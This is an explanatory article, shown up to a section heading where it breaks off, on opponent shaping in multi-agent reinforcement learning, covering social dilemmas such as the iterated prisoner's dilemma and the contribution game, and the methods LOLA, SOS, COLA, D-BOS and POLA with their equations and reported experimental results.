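# Opponent shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning: LOLA, POLA and the problem of larger groups

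## Social dilemmas and agents that learn at the same time

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. When several agents learn in the same environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing as they learn. An agent that uses opponent shaping chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the others will learn. "Opponent" is the usual word for any other agent in the game, friendly or not, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* suggests "co-player" as a less antagonistic term.

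Opponent-shaping methods grew out of work on social dilemmas, situations in which each participant gains by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone acts that way. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent works out how its own policy affects the co-player's next learning step, and reported that two self-interested agents learned to cooperate. The experiments had only two players, but traffic and climate negotiations have many more, so the main question about opponent shaping is whether it also works in larger groups.

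### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. Foerster and colleagues use these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The numbers are negative because they stand for years in prison. Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gets 1 point more by defecting (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3). The same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the single game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

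In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly. If they know which round is the last, they defect in every round, as they would in a single game. They will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, so cooperating in the previous round cannot earn later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails when the game has no known last round. Researchers then weight a reward t rounds ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and can represent the probability that the game continues after each round. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so a reward 17 rounds away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

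A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A memory-one policy depends only on the last round, so in this game five probabilities describe it completely: the chances of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments made famous. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

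Steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat if future rewards are weighted heavily enough. Each time a player cooperates, they lose 1 point now, but tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, which gains them 2 points, or 2γ after discounting. There are no later effects because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous round. Cooperating therefore adds 2γ − 1 each time, which is positive if γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.96, a player who always cooperates against tit-for-tat scores −1/(1 − γ) = −25 in total, while one who always defects scores −2γ/(1 − γ) = −48.

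Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, and neither can do better by switching strategies, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, dispute this, arguing that the best reply to a committed tit-for-tat player is to always cooperate. Both positions are defensible, because tit-for-tat and always cooperating earn the same against such a player as long as nobody defects. They differ only after a defection, when retaliating lowers the retaliator's payoff.

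Always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, because cooperating with someone who never cooperates only lowers a player's own payoff. The game has infinitely many equilibria, so learning may settle on a bad one. *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem equilibrium selection.

### Why naive learners end up defecting

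An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that encode the two players' policies (here the five probabilities, elsewhere perhaps the weights of a neural network), and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for the return that player 1 can expect. A naive learner improves its return by gradient ascent, that is, by small steps in the direction in which the return rises fastest:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

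Here δ is the step size, and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ¹, with θ² held fixed. Player 2 updates θ² in the same way, using its own return.

For memory-one policies, V¹ has an exact formula. The two policies determine the probabilities p₀ of the four outcomes in the first round and the matrix P of probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next. Then V¹ = p₀ᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r¹, where r¹ is the vector of player 1's four payoffs and I is the identity matrix. In larger games no such formula is available, so agents use policy gradient methods, which estimate the gradient from play. The agent plays many episodes, then makes each action more or less likely depending on the reward that followed it.

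In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, pairs of naive learners with exact gradients ended with an average score of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 that each player gets for mutual defection. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced the method POLA. On average, their agents cooperated 19 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation, 7 per cent after one player had defected, and practically never after mutual defection.

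All of these agents could have played tit-for-tat. To see why they don't learn it, suppose an agent's co-player cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after the agent defects. Cooperating now lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and adds 2γ(a − b) from the next round. The agent gains overall only if a − b exceeds 1/(2γ), about 0.52 for γ = 0.96. Policies at the start of training are usually close to random, so a and b are both near one half and a − b is near zero. Each agent therefore learns, correctly, that cooperating lowers its payoff now with almost no gain later, and shifts towards defection in every situation.

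One of the agents could in principle change this by becoming more reciprocal. Cooperating would then give the co-player a higher return than defecting, so the co-player would learn to cooperate. But the first agent's benefit comes through a change in θ², which the naive gradient holds constant, so the update does not reward the agent for reciprocating. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) describes such an agent as making no distinction between another learner and a tree.

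Whether naive learners come to cooperate depends on their starting policies, as the threshold of 0.52 suggests. Zhao and colleagues found that naive learning can reach tit-for-tat if it starts close enough to it, but never does so from nearly random policies. In a similar test, Lerer and Peysakhovich made conditions favourable by starting each game in a state of mutual cooperation, and varied the temptation to defect. Cooperation appeared reliably only when it was the better move even in a single round, so the game was no longer a dilemma. They attributed this to mutual defection having a larger basin of attraction, meaning that more starting policies lead to it than to any cooperative equilibrium.

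Independent learners usually defect, but not always. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps how the outcome for two reinforcement learners in the prisoner's dilemma depends on their learning rate and discount factor. The map has a region of high cooperation as well as regions of low cooperation and complete defection. To attribute cooperation to opponent shaping, an experiment therefore needs a comparison with naive learners under the same settings.

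### The coin game

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is a single labelled move. Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the coin game to study the same conflict when agents must first learn which behaviour counts as cooperation. A red and a blue player move about a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, they break even on average, because every coin earns one player 1 point and half the coins make the other player lose 2. If they leave each other's coins alone, both gain points.

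Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of selfish agents, each rewarded for its own score, and pairs of cooperative agents, rewarded for the sum of both scores, then matched them against each other. Two cooperative agents averaged 68 points each, and two selfish agents averaged 2 each. When a selfish agent met a cooperative one, the selfish agent scored 109 and the cooperative agent scored −56. These four scores have the same order as the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Later studies vary the details (Zhao and colleagues use a 3×3 grid instead of Lerer and Peysakhovich's 5×5), so raw scores from different papers are seldom comparable.

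### Reciprocity-based and unconditional cooperation

Zhao and colleagues define reciprocity-based cooperation as cooperating if and only if others cooperate. Tit-for-tat is the standard example. Unconditional cooperation means cooperating whatever the others do.

Self-interested learners should be able to sustain only conditional cooperation. An unconditional cooperator's co-player gets 0 per round by defecting and −1 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. The cooperator then gets −3 per round but would get −2 by defecting, so its gradient leads it to defect too. Researchers can produce unconditional cooperation by changing the agents' objectives, for instance by giving each agent the group's total reward. Zhao and colleagues leave such methods out of their comparisons for this reason.

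An experiment in the coin game supports the argument. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that follows a cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what its partner gains by departing from cooperation. When the total passes a limit, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. A selfish learner trained against a fixed version of this agent came to cooperate, while the same kind of learner came to exploit a fixed agent that always cooperated. So a naive learner can learn to cooperate if its partner already reciprocates, and the hard part is getting reciprocity to arise in the first place. Lerer and Peysakhovich built reciprocity into their agent by hand. Foerster and colleagues point out this limitation, and with LOLA they tried to make reciprocity emerge from the learning itself.

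Two tit-for-tat players each score −1 per round, and so do two unconditional cooperators. Whether agents have learned to reciprocate or to cooperate unconditionally therefore cannot be inferred from a high score in self-play (training or testing against copies of oneself). Zhao and colleagues also tested their trained agents against a program that always defects, which distinguishes the two strategies.

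### More than two players

The usual extension of the prisoner's dilemma to groups is the contribution game, also known as the public goods game. Each of N players decides whether to pay 1 unit into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor f, and everyone receives an equal share, contributors and non-contributors alike. If c players contribute, the payoffs are:

- c·f/N − 1 for each player who contributed
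- c·f/N for each player who did not.

A player who contributes gets back f/N of the unit, which economists call the marginal per-capita return. If f is smaller than N, the player loses money by contributing. If f is larger than 1, everybody is better off when all contribute (f − 1 each) than when nobody does (0 each). The game is a dilemma when both conditions hold (1 < f < N). With five players and f = 2, for example, a contribution costs 1 and returns 0.4 to the contributor. If all five contribute, each gains 1, but a player who free rides while the other four contribute gains 1.6.

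With N = 2 and f = 4/3, the contribution game is the prisoner's dilemma from the table above. Two contributors get 1/3 each, a lone contributor gets −1/3, the free rider gets 2/3, and two non-contributors get 0. Multiplying these payoffs by 3 and subtracting 2 gives −1, −3, 0 and −2 respectively, which doesn't change how policies rank. The dilemma is harder when f is smaller. Repeating the calculation for tit-for-tat shows that cooperation between two players gives the higher return if γ is above (2 − f)/f, which is 0.25 for f = 1.6 and 0.82 for f = 1.1.

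In 2020 Barbosa, Costa and colleagues, in *Emergence of Cooperation in N-Person Dilemmas through Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, had groups of simple independent learners play this game without opponent shaping. Cooperation fell as groups grew, for every type of agent they tried, but it did not vanish. With five players and f = 2, agents that remembered their own last move and what most of the others had done cooperated about 35 per cent of the time. Agents that used a different learning rule and also remembered exactly how many players had contributed cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, and their groups tended to settle with four contributors and one free rider.

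Some of this cooperation is fragile. For one type of agent, the cooperation rate ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 80 per cent depending on how often it tried the move it currently rated worse. Barbosa and colleagues note that agents which seldom experiment are more likely to stay with a poor policy. Groups in their study also cooperated less when more members played a version of tit-for-tat, the opposite of what the two-player results would suggest.

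Reciprocity is also less clearly defined in a group. Two players can follow the rule "cooperate if the other cooperates", but in a group of five, each player has to decide how many contributors are enough. If it withholds its own contribution, it hurts the other contributors as well as the free rider. The LessWrong post *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* expresses doubt that reciprocity between pairs would suffice for every kind of coordination in large groups, partly because each agent needs more experience to learn how to deal with all the others as the group grows.

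## LOLA: differentiating through another agent's next update

LOLA drops the naive learner's assumption that the co-player's policy is fixed. Each agent predicts the co-player's next learning step as a function of its own policy, then differentiates through that function to compute its own update.

### The learning rule

A naive player 1 tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA player 1 tries to increase

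V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

which is the return it can expect after player 2 has changed its parameters by Δθ². Foerster and colleagues assume that player 2 is a naive learner and takes one gradient step of size η on its own return:

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

This step depends on θ¹, because player 1's behaviour determines which of player 2's actions pay off. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

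V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The objective is now player 1's present return plus the change that player 2's step will bring. Player 1 differentiates it with respect to θ¹. Since Δθ² and ∇₂V¹ both depend on θ¹, the product rule adds two terms to the naive gradient ∇₁V¹:

- (∇₁∇₂V¹) Δθ², which Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, labels "anticipate"
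- η (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹, which Hutter labels "shape".

Here ∇₁∇₂ stands for a matrix of second derivatives, with a row for each parameter of player 1 and a column for each parameter of player 2. Foerster and colleagues were interested in influencing the co-player's learning, so they left out the anticipation term. Their LOLA rule is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₁∇₂V²) ∇₂V¹

The factor ∇₂V¹ measures how player 1's return would change if each of player 2's parameters rose a little, so it shows which changes in player 2's policy would benefit player 1. The factor ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in player 1's policy alters player 2's gradient, and so how much influence player 1 has over what player 2 learns. If player 1 has no such influence, or if its return doesn't depend on player 2's policy, the correction is zero and LOLA is the same as naive learning.

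The look-ahead rate η sets the weight of the correction. It is player 1's assumption about how fast player 2 learns, and it need not be accurate. Hutter treats η as a free choice for whoever deploys the agent. As η approaches zero, the agent becomes a naive learner, and a value well above player 2's real learning rate corresponds to looking several steps ahead.

### Why the correction favours reciprocity

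A simplified prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round, regardless of earlier moves. Player 1 cooperates with probability a after player 2 has cooperated, and with probability b after player 2 has defected. As before, a player who cooperates loses one point and the other player gains two.

Measured per round, player 2 gains 2γ(a − b) − 1 for each unit by which it raises q. Player 1 gains 2 − γ(a − b), because it receives 2 points when player 2 cooperates and then pays for any extra cooperation it returns. Raising a by one unit adds 2γ to player 2's incentive to cooperate, and raising b by one unit subtracts 2γ. The shaping term for a is therefore η × 2γ × (2 − γ(a − b)), and the term for b is the same with a minus sign. If all three probabilities start at one half and γ = 0.96, player 1's gradients are:

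| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| a (after player 2 cooperates) | −0.48 | +3.84η |
| b (after player 2 defects) | −0.48 | −3.84η |

At first the naive gradient lowers a and b equally, since cooperating lowers player 1's payoff by the same amount in both situations and both are equally common. As player 2 defects more often, b falls faster than a. But a starts at one half and only falls, so the difference a − b never reaches 0.52, the point at which player 2 would do better by cooperating, and player 2 learns to defect. The shaping term raises a and lowers b, which widens the difference. Once it passes 0.52, player 2's own gradient moves it towards cooperation. The shaping term does not encourage unconditional cooperation, because raising a and b together would leave player 2's incentive unchanged.

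The example also shows why η matters. If η is below 0.125, the cost of cooperating outweighs the shaping term and a falls at first, along with b. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, found a similar dependence in the full game: with a look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method they tried ended in mutual defection. (Their policies use log-odds instead of probabilities, so the two thresholds are not comparable.)

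### Predicting an update without influencing it

Before LOLA, Zhang and Lesser (2010) proposed a method that also predicts the co-player's next step. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) calls it LookAhead. In LookAhead, player 1 calculates Δθ² from the two current policies and then holds it constant while differentiating, so the gradient contains the naive and anticipation terms but no shaping term.

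In the simplified game, a look-ahead player predicts a new value of q and responds to it. Cooperating lowers its score by 1 point whatever q is, so it always lowers a and b. A more accurate prediction would not change this. Letcher and colleagues found that look-ahead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

Predicting further ahead does not help either. Willi and colleagues proved that competitive gradient descent, which earlier researchers had equated with higher-order LOLA, is higher-order look-ahead, in which each agent predicts the other's prediction and so on, without either trying to influence the other. Competitive gradient descent also ended in mutual defection, even at a high look-ahead rate. Together these results suggest that LOLA's cooperation comes from the shaping term.

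Letcher and colleagues object that LOLA's shaping term treats player 2 as if it could respond to the policy player 1 is about to adopt. But when both players update at the same time, player 2 calculates its next step from player 1's current policy. One reply is that player 2 does respond one update later, and this delay should matter little if policies change slowly. The reply is weaker when player 2 is also trying to influence player 1, as the Tandem game below shows.

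### Estimating the rule from play

In games without an exact formula for the return, agents must estimate both gradients and second derivatives from episodes they have played. Foerster and colleagues use the fact that the players choose their actions independently, given the state. Writing uᵢ for an action and s for the state, the matrix of second derivatives is the average over episodes of

Σₜ γᵗ r²ₜ (Σ ∇₁ log π¹(u¹|s)) (Σ ∇₂ log π²(u²|s))ᵀ

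where the inner sums run over all rounds up to t. Each of player 2's rewards is multiplied by two quantities: how player 1's parameters affected the probability of player 1's actions so far, and the same for player 2. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes.

*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation the estimate needs and made it easier to program. Machine-learning libraries differentiate automatically, but the usual objective for policy gradients treats part of the reward as a fixed number, so differentiating it a second time loses terms. In one small example, the true second derivative is −4 and the usual method gives −2. DiCE multiplies each reward by exp(τ − ⊥(τ)), where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the actions so far and ⊥ makes the library treat what follows as a constant. The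 factor always equals 1, but differentiating it any number of times produces the missing terms.

With DiCE, player 1 no longer needs the Taylor expansion. It can carry out the co-player's update in a simulator and differentiate through it:

1. Make a copy of θ².
2. Play a batch of episodes, and move the copy one gradient step towards a higher return for player 2. Repeat this K times.
3. Play another batch with player 1's policy and the updated copy.
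4. Differentiate player 1's return in that batch with respect to θ¹, including its effect on every step in 2.

This direct form includes both anticipation and shaping, and K can be larger than 1. With batches of 64, it learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, while the original version showed no stable learning. Zhao and colleagues use the direct form throughout their comparisons because they found it more consistent. The two forms usually lead to the same behaviour. The one exception Willi and colleagues found was Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each prefers that the other swerve. At high look-ahead rates, agents using the direct form swerved, while agents using the Taylor form crashed.

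All of these versions need information that an agent may not have. When player 2's parameters are hidden, Foerster and colleagues have player 1 fit a model by finding the parameters that make player 2's observed actions most probable, and refit it as player 2 learns. This is less reliable because many settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour. The model can therefore match player 2's actions without matching its parameters, and LOLA's update depends on both. Player 1 must also still know player 2's payoffs and learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite these requirements in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* as a reason to look for other methods. They add that gradients can explode when an agent differentiates through a long series of learning steps, because each step may amplify small changes, and that differentiating through the co-player's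 learning as well makes this worse.

### More than one co-player

With n players, the rule for player i adds one shaping term for each co-player j:

θⁱ ← θⁱ + δ ∇ᵢVⁱ + δη Σ_{j≠i} (∇ᵢ∇ⱼVʲ) ∇ⱼVⁱ

Letcher and colleagues derive this sum, including the anticipation terms, in the same way as for two players. Foerster and colleagues present the two-player case and remark that the derivation "holds for arbitrary numbers of agents". The formula does hold for any number of agents, and it gives the direction in which player i's return would rise if every co-player took one small naive step. But the derivation doesn't address whether a group of agents that all follow the formula will end up cooperating, and the two-player experiments by Foerster and colleagues could not test this.

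The outcome might differ because all n − 1 terms in the sum depend on the same policy θⁱ. With one co-player, player i can aim its reactions at that player. In the contribution game, where player i can only choose whether to contribute to the common pool, a change in its policy that leads one co-player to contribute may lead another to free ride, and the update follows the net effect. The size of that effect in larger groups depends on the payoffs and on what each player can observe.

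Player i also predicts each co-player's step separately, with everyone else's policy held fixed. This is accurate for a single step by naive learners, who do the same in their own updates. It is inaccurate over several steps, because the co-players will also respond to each other. The n-player algorithm in Zhao and colleagues' paper makes this simplification for all K steps. It also takes a lot of computation, because player i has to play (n − 1)K + 1 batches for every gradient step of its own. With K = 1, that is two batches in a two-player game and five in a five-player game.

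### The Tandem game

LOLA can make every player worse off, even with only two of them. Letcher and colleagues show this with a game about two people riding a tandem while facing in opposite directions. The riders choose how hard to pedal, x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. Each tries to minimise a loss (a return with its sign reversed):

L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x

L² = (x + y)² − 2y

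The squared term is small when the riders' efforts cancel, so that the tandem moves coherently. The other term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. Both naive gradients equal 2(x + y) − 2, so naive learners stop updating when they reach any point on the line x + y = 1. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, both losses are 0 and neither rider can lower their own loss by changing alone.

Now suppose both riders use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.25. Rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will change y by −0.1 × (2(x + y) − 2). This change is zero now but falls by 0.2 for every unit rider 1 adds to x. A lower y would help rider 1, whose loss rises by 2(x + y) = 2 per unit of y. Rider 1 therefore expects its loss to fall by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 per unit added to x, and raises x by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Rider 2 does the same with y, so they move to (0.6, 0.6), where each has a loss of 1.44 −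 1.2 = 0.24.

Against a naive learner, the same move would have worked. Rider 2 would have stayed at 0.5 for one update and then retreated to 0.45, and rider 1, staying at 0.6, would have had a loss of about −0.10. The move fails here because rider 2 makes it too. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", and later updates don't correct it. In their version of LOLA, which keeps the anticipation term, the next update takes both riders to 0.64, and they settle where x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. In 300 runs from random starting points, LOLA's losses averaged 4/9, matching the calculated value.

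The riders' combined loss is lowest when x + y = 1/2, where their average loss is −0.25, rather than on the line x + y = 1. The Tandem game is therefore also a social dilemma, in which LOLA takes the players further from the cooperative outcome than naive learning does.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1 and recalculates p at every update. With p = 0 the method is look-ahead, and with p = 1 it is LOLA. Two limits determine p:

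- If shaping would pull against the look-ahead update, SOS reduces p until the combined update again points broadly the same way as look-ahead (their inner product is positive).
- If the naive gradients of all players are small, p may not exceed their squared length, so shaping fades out near points where naive learners would stop.

At (0.5, 0.5) in the Tandem game the naive gradients are zero, so SOS sets p, its weight on the shaping term, to zero and the riders stay there. At (0.6, 0.6) the look-ahead gradient is 0.32 and the shaping term is −0.48. LOLA adds them to get −0.16, which moves both riders to 0.64. With Letcher and colleagues' settings for this game, SOS reduces p to 1/3 and gets +0.16, which moves them back to 0.56.

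The guarantees concern two kinds of point at which all naive gradients are zero. At a stable fixed point, the gradients around it do not drive the players away. At a strict saddle, they do so in at least one direction. For any number of players, smooth losses and small enough steps, Letcher and colleagues prove that:

- SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough
- if SOS converges at all, it does so to a point where the naive gradients are zero
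- from a random start near a strict saddle, SOS almost never converges to the saddle.

The theorem that SOS converges to a stable fixed point also requires the matrix of second derivatives at that point to be invertible. The matrix isn't invertible in the Tandem game, because the game has a line of fixed points. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game that motivated the method. The evidence for convergence in that game is experimental, with SOS reaching the line x + y = 1 in all 300 runs.

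Converging to stable fixed points and avoiding strict saddles doesn't guarantee cooperation. Letcher and colleagues prove that look-ahead also has both properties, yet it mostly defects in the prisoner's dilemma. SOS learned tit-for-tat there about as well as LOLA, but this result comes from two-player experiments, and the theorems for n players don't show that it holds in larger groups.

Hutter identifies a drawback of the added stability. In a simple ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either equally or 8 to 2 in its own favour, and the other can reject an unequal split, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept, since $2 is better than nothing. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate sometimes learns to reject, because rejection teaches the proposer to make fair offers. An SOS responder with a single parameter cannot learn to reject,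 because the limit that prevents arrogance forces its update to have the same sign as look-ahead's, which always favours accepting.

Hutter matched LOLA and SOS learners against each other in the Tandem game. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but LOLA was the better choice against either type, so people choosing an algorithm for their agents would face a prisoner's dilemma. Hutter also notes that the original SOS uses one value of p for all players, which assumes some coordination between them. Hutter's version has each player calculate its own p and keeps the convergence guarantees.

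### Agents that assume the other is naive

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This mistake appears to cause the trouble in the Tandem game, as earlier work had suggested. An obvious correction is higher-order LOLA, in which a second-order agent assumes that its co-player is an ordinary LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order co-player, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested second-order LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and found no gain from using it against a LOLA agent.

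Willi and colleagues examine what happens as the order increases. If the updates and their derivatives converge, the limit is consistent, meaning that each agent's assumption about the other's update is correct. But the updates may not converge. In the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, they prove that the update of order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y). On the line x + y = 1, this gives 0 for naive learning, 4 for LOLA, then 12, 28 and so on without bound. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the sequence converges. Higher orders also need higher-order derivatives, which become hard to estimate from play.

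Their own method, COLA (Consistent LOLA), looks for the consistent updates directly. If f₁ and f₂ are the two players' updates as functions of both policies, and α is the look-ahead rate, they have to satisfy

f₁ = −α ∇₁L¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂L²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)

COLA represents f₁ and f₂ with neural networks and trains them on randomly chosen pairs of policies to make the two sides of each equation agree. This needs only second derivatives, and it can succeed where higher-order LOLA diverges. COLA also worked at higher look-ahead rates than LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma at a rate of 1.0, it found a noisy strategy resembling tit-for-tat, with a total payoff close to the best possible.

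Consistency did not eliminate the arrogance, however. Willi and colleagues prove that the Tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1 has a consistent pair of updates, f₁ = f₂ = −2(x + y + 1). Naive learners would stop at any point on the line x + y = 1, but these updates equal −4 there, so both riders move away. The researchers also prove that, for any look-ahead rate, no consistent pair of linear updates has more than one of those points as a fixed point.

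On the line x + y = 1, rider 1's naive gradient is zero. If rider 2 also intends to stay put, the gradient in rider 1's consistency equation reduces to 2 ∂f₂/∂x, which is zero only if rider 2's update does not respond to x. Otherwise, rider 1 has a reason to push, even with a correct model of how rider 2 learns.

Evaluating the formulas at a look-ahead rate of 0.1 shows how much consistency helps. The row for consistent agents uses the linear solution under which the riders settle.

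| Learning rule for both riders | x + y where they settle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning, look-ahead or SOS | 1.00 | 0 |
| Consistent updates | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| LOLA, shaping term only | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| LOLA, direct form | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| LOLA, Taylor form with both terms | 1.33 | 0.44 |

Consistent agents lose about half as much as agents using the direct form of LOLA, but they still do worse than naive learners. Part of the damage comes from the mistaken assumption, and the rest comes from both riders trying to influence each other. Willi and colleagues describe this as a fundamental open problem for opponent shaping. They cover only two players in their theory and experiments and leave larger groups to future work.

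### Shaping beliefs instead of parameters

An agent's parameters are not the only thing about it that others can change. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, prove a general statement of which LOLA is one case. Suppose a co-player acts on some internal state z, and z changes by a differentiable rule that depends on θ¹. Then player 1's gradient is

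∂J/∂θ¹ + (∇₁z)ᵀ ∂J/∂z

where J is player 1's objective. If z is the co-player's parameters and the rule is a gradient step, the second part is LOLA's shaping term. The theorem is an application of the chain rule, so it shows what the methods have in common and says nothing about where they lead.

The D-BOS method takes z to be the co-player's beliefs. It is meant for games with hidden roles, in which players infer from each other's actions who is on which side. The shaper assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, calculates how its actions would change those beliefs over the next k steps, and favours actions that lead to beliefs with a high value for itself. Beliefs about a few possible roles take only a few numbers to represent, far fewer than a neural network's parameters, so the shaper can keep a separate estimate for each observer.

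Estimating each observer's view separately helped in Avalon, a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage the other three players' missions. Agents trained by a standard policy gradient method won 34 per cent of the time. D-BOS with k = 3 won 42 per cent when it assumed every observer shared its own view of the game, and 51 per cent when it estimated each view separately. Separate estimates with k = 1 did best, at 56 per cent. Looking further ahead can lower the win rate because errors in the estimated beliefs accumulate. In the six-player game Rescue-the-General, the win rate was 21 per cent at k = 3, with a large margin of error, and 7 per cent at k = 5. In a four-player coin game, the differences were within the margin of error.

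These results cover groups of more than two agents, but they concern persuasion and concealment more than reciprocity. The analysis that justifies shaping beliefs assumes that an observer's response to each possible role does not depend on the shaper's policy. D-BOS can therefore change what others believe about the shaper, whereas LOLA tries to change how others learn to act. Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOLA because they judged that LOLA would need too much computation in these games. They tested their agents only against co-players that had trained alongside them.

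## POLA: making the update independent of how a policy is written down

LOLA computes its correction from derivatives with respect to policy parameters, but many different parameter settings can encode the same behaviour. Zhao and colleagues showed that LOLA's outcome depends on which of these settings an agent uses. Their method, proximal LOLA (POLA), limits each learning step by how much the agent's behaviour changes rather than how much its parameters change.

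### Same behaviour, different update

A very small network might multiply its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. Weights of 1 and 1 then give the same output as weights of 4 and 1/4. If the return rises by g for each unit increase in w₁w₂, a gradient step of size δ changes this product by about δg(w₁² + w₂²), which is 2δg for the first pair of weights and 16δg for the second. Two networks that behaved identically before the step therefore behave differently after it. In a larger network, rescaling weights affects some parts of the policy more than others, so the change can differ in direction as well as size.

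Zhao and colleagues showed this with two networks that had the same architecture and the same policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but different weights. After one LOLA update, their probabilities of cooperating differed greatly.

Every method based on ordinary gradients has this property. For a single agent with one best policy, it may only affect how fast the agent learns. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which has many equilibria, it can also affect which one the agents reach.

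To isolate the effect, Zhao and colleagues rewrote a five-state policy in new coordinates. The original policy stores the log-odds of cooperating in each state, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). In the new coordinates, the agent stores five numbers φₛ, one for each state. The number for the state in which the agent cooperated and the other player defected, φ*, is still the log-odds of cooperating there. In each of the other four states, the log-odds are φₛ − 2φ*. This transformation is invertible, so the agent can still represent every policy it could before.

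The new coordinates do change learning, however. Suppose the agent's return falls by 1 for every unit added to any of the five log-odds. In the original table, a gradient step lowers all five by δ. In the new coordinates, adding 1 to φ* adds 1 to the log-odds of cooperating after being exploited and subtracts 2 from each of the other four, so the gradient for φ* is −1 + 8 = 7. The step then raises the first log-odds by 7δ and lowers each of the others by 15δ. Both steps increase the return but lead towards different policies.

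With the same change of coordinates, LOLA agents learned to defect instead of reciprocating. The table gives the average probability that a LOLA agent cooperated after 20 training runs with f = 1.33, which makes the game almost exactly the standard prisoner's dilemma.

| How the agents encode their policies | After both cooperated | After only the other cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After both defected | First round |
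|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with an ordinary table learned tit-for-tat, while those with a transformed table learned a policy of cooperating only after being exploited. Exploitation almost never happens when both players start by defecting. Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each encoding and reported the best results, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

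Nobody would use the transformed table in practice, but neural networks are the usual choice for larger games. LOLA's outcome with neural networks depended heavily on the payoffs. After mutual cooperation, the agents cooperated 3 per cent of the time at f = 1.1 and 97 per cent at f = 1.6, while agents with ordinary tables learned tit-for-tat at both values.

### When the co-player's parameters are hidden

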